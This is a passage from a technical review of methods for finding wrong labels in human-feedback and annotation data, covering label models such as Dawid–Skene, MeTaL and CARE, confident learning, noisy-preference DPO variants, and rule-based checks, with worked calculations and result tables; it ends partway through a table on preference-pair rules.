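In the 2017 method, a conflict between "unsafe: no" and self-harm content affects the estimate of the annotator's overall error rate, but no rule directly changes the estimate of whether that particular answer is unsafe. To find individual wrong labels, a developer should add the rule that if an answer truly contains self-harm content, it is truly unsafe. A conference reviewer asked why the method didn't connect the true labels in this way. The better-than-chance rules would still be necessary, since setting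 every unknown to 0.5 also satisfies the added rule.

A single error rate can also hide serious failures. If 1% of answers give self-harm instructions, an annotator who never marks any has an error rate of only 1%. Separate rates for missed cases and false alarms would show that the annotator misses every case. For labels chosen from a menu, *Split the Labor* (2026) recommends recording how often a source confuses each label with each of the others. Choosing "refusal", for example, is stronger evidence against "partial answer" than leaving the question blank.

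Reliable annotators can also disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation in labels into parts due to the item, the annotator and unstable judgments by the same person. The 2017 method has no term for item difficulty, so an annotator who receives more ambiguous answers may appear less accurate. It also assumes that every question has one true answer. Someone with unusual but consistent values could therefore get a high error rate for disagreeing with the majority.

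Shared errors are the most serious problem. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) points out that a common independence assumption requires annotators' errors to be unrelated to what the text says. This is unlikely when the instructions leave gaps and annotators fill them with their own reasoning. Reward heads on a shared network are not independent either.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes how a classifier learned such shared errors from 400,000 labeled documents. The categories had unclear boundaries, so the labels repeatedly erred in the same direction, and the classifier became confident in the wrong labels. If most annotators and classifiers share such an error, the better-than-chance assumption is false for the affected answers, and the method will tend to flag the minority's correct labels as errors.

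A developer can guard against shared errors by having reviewers carefully check a sample of answers, because the method can also use known labels. Reviewers should choose some of these answers at random, since answers that break no rule may contain the shared errors.

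## What do weak supervision frameworks add?

*Weak supervision* means training on labels combined from several cheap and fallible sources, such as keyword rules, crowd workers and existing classifiers. A *label model* estimates how reliable each source is and weights its votes accordingly. The method in the previous section, which applied logical rules to error rates, is closely related. Weak supervision also has methods for comparing sources that label different concepts and, more recently, for handling sources that share a bias. Some of its tests use feedback on language models, but none was designed to find wrong human labels.

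### How a label model learns from disagreement

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known early label model, a way to combine several doctors' assessments of the same patients when nobody knew which were correct. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each doctor gives each label when the guessed truth is "yes" and when it is "no". It uses these rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

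In 2016, Alexander Ratner and others at Stanford applied the same idea to programs, in a method called data programming. A developer writes *labeling functions*, short programs that either label an item or abstain. For example, one function might vote "refusal" whenever a chatbot's answer starts with "I can't help with". The software package Snorkel fits a label model to the functions' votes and gives each label a probability. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier, the *end model*, on these probabilities. The end model can learn to recognize refusals whose wording none of the functions cover.

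With three sources, the reliabilities follow from a short calculation. In the previous section's example, annotators A and B agreed on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, which implied error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. To derive these rates, rescale each annotator's accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, and rescale agreement in the same way:

a = 2 × accuracy − 1

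c = 2 × agreement − 1

If the annotators make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on both labels, each rescaled agreement is the product of two rescaled accuracies:

c_AB = a_A × a_B = 0.48

c_AC = a_A × a_C = 0.32

c_BC = a_B × a_C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only A:

a_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So a_A is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. The square root could also be −0.8, which gives the reversed solution from the previous section.

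The accuracies determine how much each vote counts. Suppose A calls an answer unsafe while B and C call it safe, and safe and unsafe answers are equally common. The probability that A is right and the others are wrong is proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. The opposite case gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056, so "safe" has a probability of only 51%. A majority vote would record "safe" with no sign of doubt, but the label model shows that the answer needs review.

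### Sources that label different concepts

Data programming originally handled each label separately. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) extended it to several related labels with a system called MeTaL. The developer supplies a *task graph*, which defines the combinations of labels an item can have.

In their example, the first task is to decide whether a name refers to a person or an organization. The second is to choose among "doctor", "lawyer" and "not applicable", and the third among "hospital", "office" and "not applicable". Only four of the 18 possible combinations make sense. The graph covers subsumption (a doctor has to be a person) and exclusivity (no person can be a hospital), and the "not applicable" labels work as type checks.

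These rules let a label model compare sources that never label the same concept. Suppose a classifier detects only self-harm instructions, a keyword program detects only unsafe answers, and an annotator marks only clean refusals. If the label model treats the three concepts separately, each has only one source, so there is no agreement to measure. But the rules in the running example imply that an answer containing self-harm instructions is unsafe and is not a clean refusal. The classifier's "yes" can therefore agree or conflict with the other two sources, which provides evidence about how reliable each source is.

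MeTaL's estimator generalizes the three-annotator calculation:

1. It runs all the sources on unlabeled items and measures how strongly each pair of outputs varies together. The results form a covariance matrix.
2. It inverts this matrix. If two sources are independent once the true labels are known, their entry in the inverse equals −z_i × z_j, where z_i reflects how closely output i follows the true labels.
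3. It searches for the values of z that best fit all of these products.
4. It converts z into accuracies, using the share of items that have each true label. The developer must know this share or estimate it separately.
5. It combines the sources' outputs into a probability for each allowed combination of labels, and the end model trains on these probabilities.

The third step again recovers unknown numbers from their products, which determine the numbers except for their signs. It uses only pairs of independent sources, so the developer also has to specify which sources depend on each other. MeTaL checks whether the remaining pairs are enough for a unique solution. Ratner and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that halves when the number of unlabeled items quadruples.

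They tested the system on classifying names in text, identifying relations between them, and sorting radiology reports by urgency. The tasks had an average of 13 sources each, many of them only a few lines of code. The table shows the end model's accuracy after training on different labels.

| Training labels | Names | Relations | Radiology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–350 hand-labeled items | 63.7% | 28.4% | 62.7% | 51.6% |
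| Majority vote | 76.9% | 43.9% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Data programming, each task separately | 78.4% | 49.0% | 75.8% | 67.7% |
| MeTaL | 82.2% | 56.7% | 76.6% | 71.8% |

The rules between tasks seem to account for only a small part of the gain. When Ratner and colleagues used their own algorithm to estimate accuracies for each task separately, the average fell by just 1.3 points. Allowing a source to have a different accuracy for each label it can produce contributed 2.8 points. This suits programs that can only vote for one label or abstain. The majority vote in the table also followed the task graph from broad labels to narrow ones, so its lower score isn't due to a lack of rules.

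MeTaL creates training labels, but a developer could also use it to check existing ones by treating the annotators as sources and flagging any label that gets a low probability. Two of its assumptions would cause problems. First, each source's labels must form an allowed combination, so a single source can't mark one answer as both "instructions: yes" and "unsafe: no". The developer would have to enter the two labels as separate sources that depend on each other. Second, the version that Ratner and colleagues describe in detail assumes that when a source gives a wrong label, every other label is equally likely to be the true one. But an answer wrongly marked as a refusal is probably a partial answer rather than a full one.

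### Extending preference data with simple rules

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) applied Snorkel to preference pairs. Their labeling functions compared two answers and voted for one or abstained. For example, one function favored the longer answer, and others favored the answer with more numbers, a more positive tone or less varied vocabulary. For HH-RLHF, they also used lists of offensive and harmful words.

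For most datasets, the researchers kept between 1% and 10% of the original labels and used them to design the functions and fit the label model. They replaced the remaining labels with the label model's output and trained reward models on various mixtures of original and weak labels. MT-Bench, in which mostly graduate students compared chatbot answers, was too small for this, so they kept all its original training labels and generated new pairs of answers for the label model to judge. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well a reward model predicts the preferred answer, with a maximum of 100.

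| Dataset | Original labels used | F1 without weak labels | Best F1 with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | No gain |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | No gain |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,828 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| MT-Bench | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

On HH-RLHF, the gain disappeared once about 7,000 human labels were available, probably because the weak labels were poor. The length function agreed with the human label only 52% of the time, and the label model only 53%. A reward model trained on 7,236 human labels already did better than that, so the weak labels could add little. On UltraFeedback, with 2,419 original labels, adding 1,890 weak ones raised the score by two points, but adding 21,242 lowered it by two.

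Even the small gains are uncertain, because each is the best of several runs that Hauptvogel and colleagues compared on the evaluation data. The large gain on MT-Bench was measured on only 386 test pairs, and the scores there fluctuated a lot. The longer answer was also the preferred one in 70% of the MT-Bench pairs on which the length function voted, so a reward model could score well largely by learning to favor longer answers.

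One incidental result does concern wrong labels. The label model agreed with 57% of the labels in the original version of UltraFeedback, which has inconsistent overall scores, and 64% in a version with scores recalculated from ratings of specific qualities. The inconsistency is probably the scoring bug described earlier. Low agreement with simple rules could therefore be a sign that a whole dataset is faulty. However, the two versions also differ in how their answer pairs were selected, which may explain some of the gap.

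All the functions voted on which answer was better, and no rule connected different concepts. As a result, the label model had no information about whether an answer was correct. For example, the two answers to a request for the year Nebraska joined the union were "1867" and "What year?". The human annotator chose "1867", but the label model chose "What year?".

### Combining many AI verifiers

Label models work much better when the sources are stronger. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and AI judges. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Weaver had to select a correct one.

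The best and worst individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weaver converts each verifier's score into a "correct" or "incorrect" vote and removes verifiers whose votes are too one-sided to be useful. A label model then estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones. As in the three-annotator example, it derives these rates from how often pairs of verifiers give the same vote. Weaver selects the answer with the highest probability of being correct.

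| Way of selecting an answer | Hard science questions (GPQA) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer among the 100 | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Average score of ten top-ranked reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver came within about four points of perfect selection, helped by filtering its verifiers and using some correct labels as well as by its label model. Its average rose from 79.4% to 85.2% when it dropped verifiers that accepted or rejected nearly everything. It needs the correct labels to estimate the share of correct answers and to decide what score counts as a "correct" vote. In one comparison, the average was 79.0% with a fixed cutoff, 84.5% with cutoffs based on labels for 1% of the data, and 87.5% with labels for 5%.

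Learning the weights from agreement still saves a lot of labeling. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained ordinary weighted combinations on 1% of the labels instead of all of them, accuracy dropped by about 20% on average.

As in the preference study, every source votes on one label, here "correct", and the system uses no relations between concepts. The questions also have definite answers, unlike many questions about helpfulness or harm. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

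### Why a shared bias looks like reliability

Label models reward agreement, and sources that make the same mistakes agree with each other. Suppose annotator A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 80% of the time. B and C both tend to trust a polite tone, so they are wrong together on 12% of items. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 4%. A agrees with each of them on 74% of items, but they agree with each other on 84%. The three-annotator calculation then gives these results:

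| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 79% |
| B | 80% | 91% |
| C | 80% | 91% |

A, the best annotator, now appears to be the worst. When B and C both disagree with A, the label model gives their answer a probability of 97%, although A is right in 60% of those cases. A program that flagged unlikely labels would flag A's label in all of these cases, and 60% of the flags would be wrong.

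Despite this problem, agreement is still a popular measure of quality. For example, *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among automated sources to decide which labels on steps of biological reasoning are reliable.

If the developer knows that B and C are connected, the label model can ignore the agreement between them, but the two remaining agreement rates cannot determine three accuracies. Adding a fourth, independent annotator D, who is right 70% of the time, would solve this. A, B and D agree with one another at the rates in the first example, so the calculation again gives 90% for A and 80% for B. MeTaL handles connected sources in this way and also estimates how their errors are correlated. This only works if someone identifies the connection and enough independent sources remain.

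*Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2020) describes a method that takes an expected error rate for each source as given, so it doesn't need to infer reliability from agreement between sources. The developer can get these rates from past performance or an expert's knowledge, and the paper also gives guidelines for estimating them. The method then searches for labels that would give every source its expected rate. These constraints concern error rates, not logical relations between concepts. Ten copies of one source impose the same constraint as a single copy, so they can't outvote an independent source.

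### Modeling the shared cause

Often the cause of a shared bias is unknown and affects most of the sources. For example, many AI judges favor long or confident answers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as the result of the answer's true quality and one or more hidden *confounders*, other influences that several judges share.

CARE-SVD, the first version of the method, starts from the same kind of inverse matrix as MeTaL. Each hidden cause contributes one pattern of products z_i × z_j, and these patterns add together. CARE-SVD separates them from any direct links between particular judges and treats the strongest pattern as quality.

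However, data on pairs of judges can fit more than one set of hidden causes, so the second version, CARE-Tensor, divides the judges into three groups with no direct links between them and measures how all three groups' scores vary together. Under certain conditions, this is enough to identify each cause separately.

In a controlled test, Zhao and colleagues combined ten AI judges, two human annotators and two simple programs, one of which scored answers by their length. CARE-SVD found a quality factor and a separate length factor. The length program had a weight of 0.74 on the length factor, and a small AI judge, Gemma 3 1B, had 0.60. The two human annotators had weights below 0.1 on length and about 0.34 on quality. The method therefore separated the human judgments from a length bias without prior information about that bias.

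They then compared CARE with other methods on 12 public datasets, using 11 to 20 AI judges. Five contain preference pairs, including Chatbot Arena, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers. The table shows how often each method's combined verdict matched the recorded preference.

| Method | PKU, better answer | PKU, safer answer | Better summary | SHP (Reddit) | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
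| Majority vote | 70.1% | 69.8% | 60.0% | 62.6% | 51.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 55.1% | 54.8% | 70.5% | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| CARE-SVD | 69.1% | 69.0% | 69.5% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| CARE-Tensor | 77.9% | 73.1% | 81.4% | 69.5% | 56.4% |

On the two PKU datasets, the Dawid–Skene model did about 15 points worse than majority vote. A standard label model without confounders did almost as badly, at about 57%. This result fits the objection about shared bias, although the experiment doesn't prove that shared bias was the cause. On summaries, the Dawid–Skene model did about ten points better than majority vote. Developers can't assume that a label model will improve on majority vote, and should test both on carefully reviewed answers.

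CARE-Tensor did best on three of these five datasets, and CARE-SVD did best on Chatbot Arena. MACE, an older label model, was slightly ahead on the safety comparisons, at 73.5%. The two versions of CARE differed by 15 points on SHP. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset as labeled examples for tuning. On datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the smallest error in all six tests. The headline result there is a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback relative to majority vote, which is poorly suited to numerical scores. The reduction was about 8% relative to the best rival method.

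### What this can and cannot repair

CARE can separate a bias from quality only if the two leave different patterns in the scores. The length factor in the controlled test was easy to find because it strongly affected two sources and hardly affected the others. If each judge's response to length is proportional to its response to quality, the two causes form a single pattern and CARE-SVD cannot separate them.

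The method must also identify which factor represents quality. Choosing the strongest one worked on all six datasets with numerical ratings. But in a simulation where most of the scores depended only on the confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell to about chance as the confounder grew stronger, because it treated the confounder as quality. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but Zhao and colleagues had given it the correct grouping of the judges and some labeled examples to identify the quality factor. Without such examples, the mathematics can find two causes but can't determine which one the developer cares about.

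A bias that affects every source equally leaves no pattern, so only outside information, such as the reviewers' checks described in the previous section, can reveal it.

A logical rule can sometimes supply such information, because it connects the biased label to another question. Suppose every source misses danger in long, polite answers when judging whether they are unsafe, but most still recognize self-harm instructions. Because the votes on "unsafe" all agree, neither a Dawid–Skene model nor CARE would detect the error. The rule that self-harm instructions imply "unsafe" would expose the conflict. To weigh that conflict properly, a label model would need both MeTaL's allowed combinations and CARE's hidden causes. CARE has a single quality factor and no rules between concepts. MeTaL can handle dependent sources only if the developer can specify or estimate which ones are connected.

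## Do rule checks find errors that ordinary label-noise detection misses?

Most programs that look for wrong labels don't use logical rules. Curtis Northcutt and others published the best-known method, *confident learning*, in 2021, and the program Cleanlab applies it. The method flags a label when a classifier trained on the same data gives it a low probability. It finds many scattered mistakes but tends to miss those that annotators repeat, because the classifier learns them too. A rule could expose some repeated mistakes because it adds knowledge that doesn't come from the labels. However, there are few tests of rule checks, and most use data other than human feedback.

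### How confident learning works

Confident learning starts from held-out predictions, so the classifier has never trained on the item it judges. It then takes three steps:

1. For each label, it averages the probability that the classifier gives this label on the items that carry it. The average becomes the label's threshold.
2. It counts an item as probably mislabeled if the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold.
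3. It uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong and flags about that many, starting with the most doubtful.

Suppose the classifier gives "unsafe" an average probability of 0.8 on answers that annotators marked unsafe. An answer marked "unsafe: no" becomes suspect only if the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of at least 0.8. For a rare concept, the average might be 0.4, and a probability of 0.4 would be enough to make a "no" label suspect.

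The original method assumes that each item has exactly one label. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues, 2022) extends it to items with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. The extended method flags an item if any of its labels looks wrong. To rank items for review, it scores each recorded label by the probability that the classifier gives it, then combines the scores, with the lowest counting for 80% of the result and the others sharing the rest.

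One test used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos with tags such as "eyeglasses", "smiling" and "no beard". Of the 100 photos with the lowest scores, 67 had a wrong or missing tag, compared with 15 of 100 random photos. Many of the errors involved the "no beard" tag, which applies to a large share of the photos but is often missing.

### What separate scores leave out

In an earlier example, an annotator marked an answer "unsafe: no", while the held-out predictions were 0.9 for self-harm content and 0.45 for "unsafe". Suppose the annotator had also correctly marked the answer as containing self-harm content. The table compares this record with the correct one, and a lower score is more suspicious.

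| Record | Score for "self-harm content" | Score for "unsafe" | Pooled score | Pooled score after applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content: yes. Unsafe: no. | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Self-harm content: yes. Unsafe: yes. | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The first record breaks the rule that self-harm content is unsafe, but without the rule it looks less suspicious than the correct record. Confident learning wouldn't flag it either, because its probability of "unsafe" is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.8. Applying the rule raises that probability to 0.89, which passes the threshold, and makes the first record look more suspicious than the correct one. Developers can combine the two approaches because confident learning accepts probabilities from any classifier, including those corrected with a rule.

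Thyagarajan and colleagues rely on the classifier to learn the relations between labels. They recommend training one classifier on all the labels, rather than a separate one for each, so that it can learn which labels tend to occur together. That should help with common combinations, and a good classifier would rarely give 0.9 and 0.45 in a case like this. But it can learn the relation only from the labels, so if annotators often forget to mark self-harm answers as unsafe, it learns that the two labels are only loosely connected. Treating every combination of labels as its own class would preserve the relations, but Thyagarajan and colleagues rejected this because the number of combinations doubles with each label, and 50 labels already give more than a quadrillion.

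### An audit of 400,000 documents

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, cited in the section on conflicting labels for its shared errors, also measured how many of those errors confident learning finds. Seven student volunteers spent about two years comparing every page with written criteria for 16 categories, such as "letter", "memo" and "invoice". The project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted. In the test set of 40,000 pages, 11.8% of the labels were wrong or uncertain.

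The researchers then ran Cleanlab at its default settings on the predictions of 11 classifiers. Depending on the classifier, between 40% and 57% of the flags were right, but they covered only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. Cleanlab estimated the error rate at 2% to 6%, which was far too low. The most accurate classifier found the fewest errors, presumably because it had learned the mistaken conventions best. Flagging every page on which the classifier disagreed with the label found more of the wrong labels but still missed over 60% of them.

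The results varied by category. These figures are averages over the 11 classifiers:

| Category | Labels wrong or unsure | Pages flagged | Flags that were right | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 68.5% | 12.3% |
| Form | 16.5% | 10.6% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 29.3% | 40.2% |

The problem is clearest in the "letter" category, where nearly a third of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories. Of the 3,878 that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos, so the classifiers could learn that mistake from thousands of examples.

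A rule check couldn't find errors from the original labels alone, because each page has only one category and there is no second label for it to conflict with. But the written criteria connect the categories to features of the page. Memos often have "To", "From" and "Subject" headings, a handwritten letter belongs under "handwritten", and checks belong under "budget" rather than "invoice". A developer could label these features on a modest number of pages, train a classifier for each, and flag any "letter" that is handwritten or has memo headings. These classifiers wouldn't inherit the errors in the categories, since they would learn from different labels. The audit didn't try this, but 272 of the misfiled letters were handwritten, so the handwriting rule alone could have found errors.

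### Finding flipped preferences

Many recent methods for noisy preference data build on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The chatbot's own probabilities supply the scores. For each pair, the program calculates

margin = β × [ln(p_chosen / q_chosen) − ln(p_rejected / q_rejected)]

where p is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to an answer, q is the probability from the model it started as, and β is a constant. A positive margin means that training has shifted the chatbot toward the chosen answer. A strongly negative one, despite a label that pushes the other way, suggests that the annotator's choice is reversed. The logic is the same as in confident learning, except that the model is training on the labels it judges.

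In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) turn the margin into three weights for how well it fits a correct label, a flipped label and a near tie. Training then moves the chatbot toward the recorded choice, away from it, or in neither direction. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the "flipped" weight averaged 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest.

They summarize this separation with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here it was 0.73. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a developer can't tell from it what share of the flags will be right.

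The method did much worse when Cho and colleagues corrupted what they call hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.29 with 5% corruption and 0.59 with 30%. A value below 0.5 means the method tended to rate the corrupted pairs as less suspicious than the others. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights are meant to guide training and are not proof of which labels are wrong.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means training uses the label as it stands and 0 means training reverses it. Luo et al. tested the method on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. It flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the correct ones. Between 24% and 50% of its flags were right, and the higher figures were partly due to more labels having been flipped.

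Chatbots trained on the reweighted labels still won 53–55% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections were no more likely than random ones to fall on flipped pairs. A method can therefore improve training without being good at finding wrong labels, so a better chatbot is poor evidence that reviewers should follow the method's flags.

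### What one annotation can reveal

Part of the difficulty is that a preference label carries little information. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by a true margin of 2, so that 88% of careful annotators prefer A, and suppose 10% of all labels are flipped. The dataset records a preference for B. There are two explanations:

the annotator preferred A, and the label is flipped: 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088

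the annotator really preferred B: 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.108

The label is therefore more likely to be a sincere minority opinion than an error, even though the calculation uses the true margin, which no real classifier has access to.

Luo and colleagues turn this into a general limit. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct, the best possible method misjudges it with probability

1 / (1 + e^|true margin|)

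At a margin of 2, 12% of careful annotators would prefer the other answer. Identifying every flip among n pairs with one annotation each requires margins of about ln n, which is about 12 for the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. At that margin, only about six careful annotators in a million would prefer the other answer, and few real choices are so one-sided. In simulations with known flips only on pairs with a margin of at least 3.5, the method found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the pairs it flagged were flipped. The poor results on the language model are therefore probably due more to close calls and inaccurate margins than to the method itself.

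The limit applies only when a single annotation is the only evidence. A second annotator adds evidence. Labels for related concepts do too, so rules that use them could in principle do better than any method that uses the preference alone.

### Why random flips are an easy test

Random flips are as likely to affect obvious choices as close ones. As long as they affect fewer than half of the labels, they weaken a preference in the data without reversing it, so the model can still learn the right order. The flipped pairs then stand out because their labels disagree with the model's predictions.

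Real mistakes depend on what the annotator is reading. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) imitated this by linking the chance of a flip to features such as answer length and flipping every pair whose chance exceeded 80%. Most labels were therefore wrong for some kinds of pair, leaving the model no correct majority to learn from. They trained a small chatbot with DPO and with four alternatives, three of them designed to tolerate noisy labels. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped this way, it ranked 48–54% of clean test pairs correctly, which is about chance, whichever method was used.

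Xu and colleagues' method, which learns how the chance of a flip depends on the content, ranked 71% correctly. The comparison favors this method because the simulated flips came from the same type of statistical model that it fits. It would have less of an advantage on errors whose causes were left out of the model.

### Rules for objects that labelers missed

The most practical test of rule-like checks on human labels comes from self-driving cars. Labelers draw boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians in the car's sensor data, and the worst errors are objects with no box. Confident learning scores existing labels, so in its basic form it can't detect a truck that a labeler overlooked.

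Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, built a program called Fixy that looks for such gaps. A *learned observation assertion* states which properties of an object to examine, and the program learns from existing labels which values are normal. It works as follows:

1. A trained model predicts boxes in each frame.
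2. The program links predicted and human boxes that overlap in the same frame, and boxes that overlap from one frame to the next. The linked boxes form a track, which should be a single object moving through the scene.
3. It discards every track that contains a human box.
4. It ranks the remaining tracks by how normal their size and speed are. A truck-sized box that moves at a plausible speed for several frames is probably a real truck that the labelers missed.

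The researchers reviewed up to ten of the program's top suggestions per scene. On a public dataset from Lyft, 69% were real omissions, compared with 32% for an earlier hand-written consistency check with its flags in random order and 39% with them ordered by the model's confidence. Those figures leave out scenes where the researchers found no errors, so the share of correct flags would be lower across the whole dataset. On the researchers' own data, the program reached 76% and the check ordered by confidence reached 71%. The model used there had trained on audited labels, and with its better predictions the simple check was nearly as good as the program.

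To measure how much Fixy missed, researchers exhaustively searched one 15-second scene and found 24 overlooked objects, 18 of which Fixy had listed. One object Fixy found was a motorcycle visible for less than a second, which the organization's own audit had also missed.

Fixy's rules are mostly statistical. It has no list of labels that exclude or imply one another, and Kang and colleagues didn't compare it with confident learning. Its search for omissions does carry over to human feedback. Multi-label confident learning can score unticked boxes if the annotation form records each one as "no". But if an empty box may also mean that the annotator never considered the question, detecting a missing label requires a prediction from another source.

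### Rules that detect a classifier's errors

*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) uses rules closer to the ones in the running example. Its classifiers give each image a broad label and a narrow one, such as "tank" and "T-72". An *error detection rule* lists the conditions under which a label is probably wrong. For example, "tank" is suspect if the narrow label isn't one of the six tank models in the dataset.

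An algorithm writes these rules by choosing, for each label, the conditions that best predict the classifier's mistakes on the training images. The algorithm can also use predictions from a second classifier and from small classifiers for single labels. The table compares the rules with a neural network trained to detect the same mistakes. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found, and its maximum is 100.

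| Dataset | F1, neural detector | F1, learned rules | Images that break the hierarchy | Images with a wrong narrow label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2 | 83.2 | 7.8% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet50 | 69.0 | 77.8 | 1.2% | 14.2% |
| OpenImage36 | 63.7 | 65.8 | 3.0% | 42.3% |

The learned rules did best on all three datasets, but most of the detection must have come from the extra classifiers that the neural detector didn't have, not from the hierarchy. On ImageNet50, about 300 of the 2,100 test images had a wrong narrow label, but only 25 had labels that contradicted each other, so checking the hierarchy alone would have found at most 8% of the images with errors. The limits for the other two datasets are 17% and 7%. Mistaking one type of tank for another doesn't break the hierarchy's rules, and when a single network produces both labels, a serious mistake often makes both wrong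 in the same way.

These were errors in a classifier's predictions, not in human labels. Comparing human labels with a separately trained classifier's predictions should reveal more contradictions than comparing two outputs of one network. Still, the experiment suggests that developers should expect little from checking one source against itself.

The algorithm also recovered most of the hierarchy's rules from the data, which could help developers who don't have a complete list. They would have to review the rules it suggests, because faulty labels could lead it to learn a common mistake as a rule.

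### The closest test on human feedback

Neither of the rule studies used human feedback. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) came closest to a comparison on such data in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, where they looked for contradictions between the labels of similar items. Their check tests whether annotators treat similar cases alike, whereas a logical rule relates two labels of the same answer.

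For each preference pair in HH-RLHF, the program finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. It asks a language model which answer a person would prefer, first with no example and then with one of the similar pairs and its label as an example. If the examples make the recorded choice much less probable, the program flags the label as conflicting with its neighbors. It also flags labels that the examples make much more probable, because the model usually gave these choices a very low probability without an example. It flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 pairs. An AI judge then compared each flagged pair with the neighbor that contradicted it most, and found the flagged label at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs.

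Labels that conflicted with their neighbors looked ordinary on their own, but after a similar example, the probability of the recorded choice typically fell to about a quarter of its previous value. According to Song and colleagues, filters that score each record alone before training miss more than 99% of these labels. The AI judge classified about a third of the most extreme cases as real errors, so comparing related records does expose mistakes that those filters miss.

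This doesn't show that confident learning would miss the same errors. The filters used a model that had not trained on the dataset, whereas confident learning trains a classifier on it, and that classifier can learn the same conventions from the same neighbors. The verdicts are also uncertain, because no person confirmed them and three AI judges from different companies all agreed on only 48% of the flagged pairs in the test set.

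On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, Song and colleagues used something closer to an explicit rule: two similar answers with the same flaw shouldn't receive opposite ratings. They took top-rated answers that made the model worse at predicting other top-rated answers and matched them with similar low-rated answers. The AI judge confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 matches, compared with 4 of 70 when the program hadn't flagged the top-rated answers. The confirmed errors included invented citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions, which people may well overlook when they read a fluent answer on its own.

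Repairing the flagged labels in HH-RLHF and retraining raised accuracy on the full test set from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one training run per version. Deleting every flagged pair, without using a judge, raised it to 68.79%. As with flipped preferences, the training result gives little indication of how many flags were right.

To compare rule checks with confident learning directly, a developer would need a set of answers that people had labeled for several related concepts and that reviewers had then carefully relabeled in full. Each method would flag the same number of answers, and the developer would examine the errors that only one method found.

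## What can be checked when the label is a preference between two answers?

Exclusivity, subsumption and type checks need at least two labels on the same answer, but many preference pairs have only one label, "A is better". The rules for comparisons also need more than one judgment, so either the judge must compare the same answers in several ways or someone must rate the answers separately. Developers use both people and language models as judges.

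| Rule | What it requires | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The same answer wins when the judge sees the two in reverse order, so "the first" becomes "the second" | The position of an answer says nothing about its quality |
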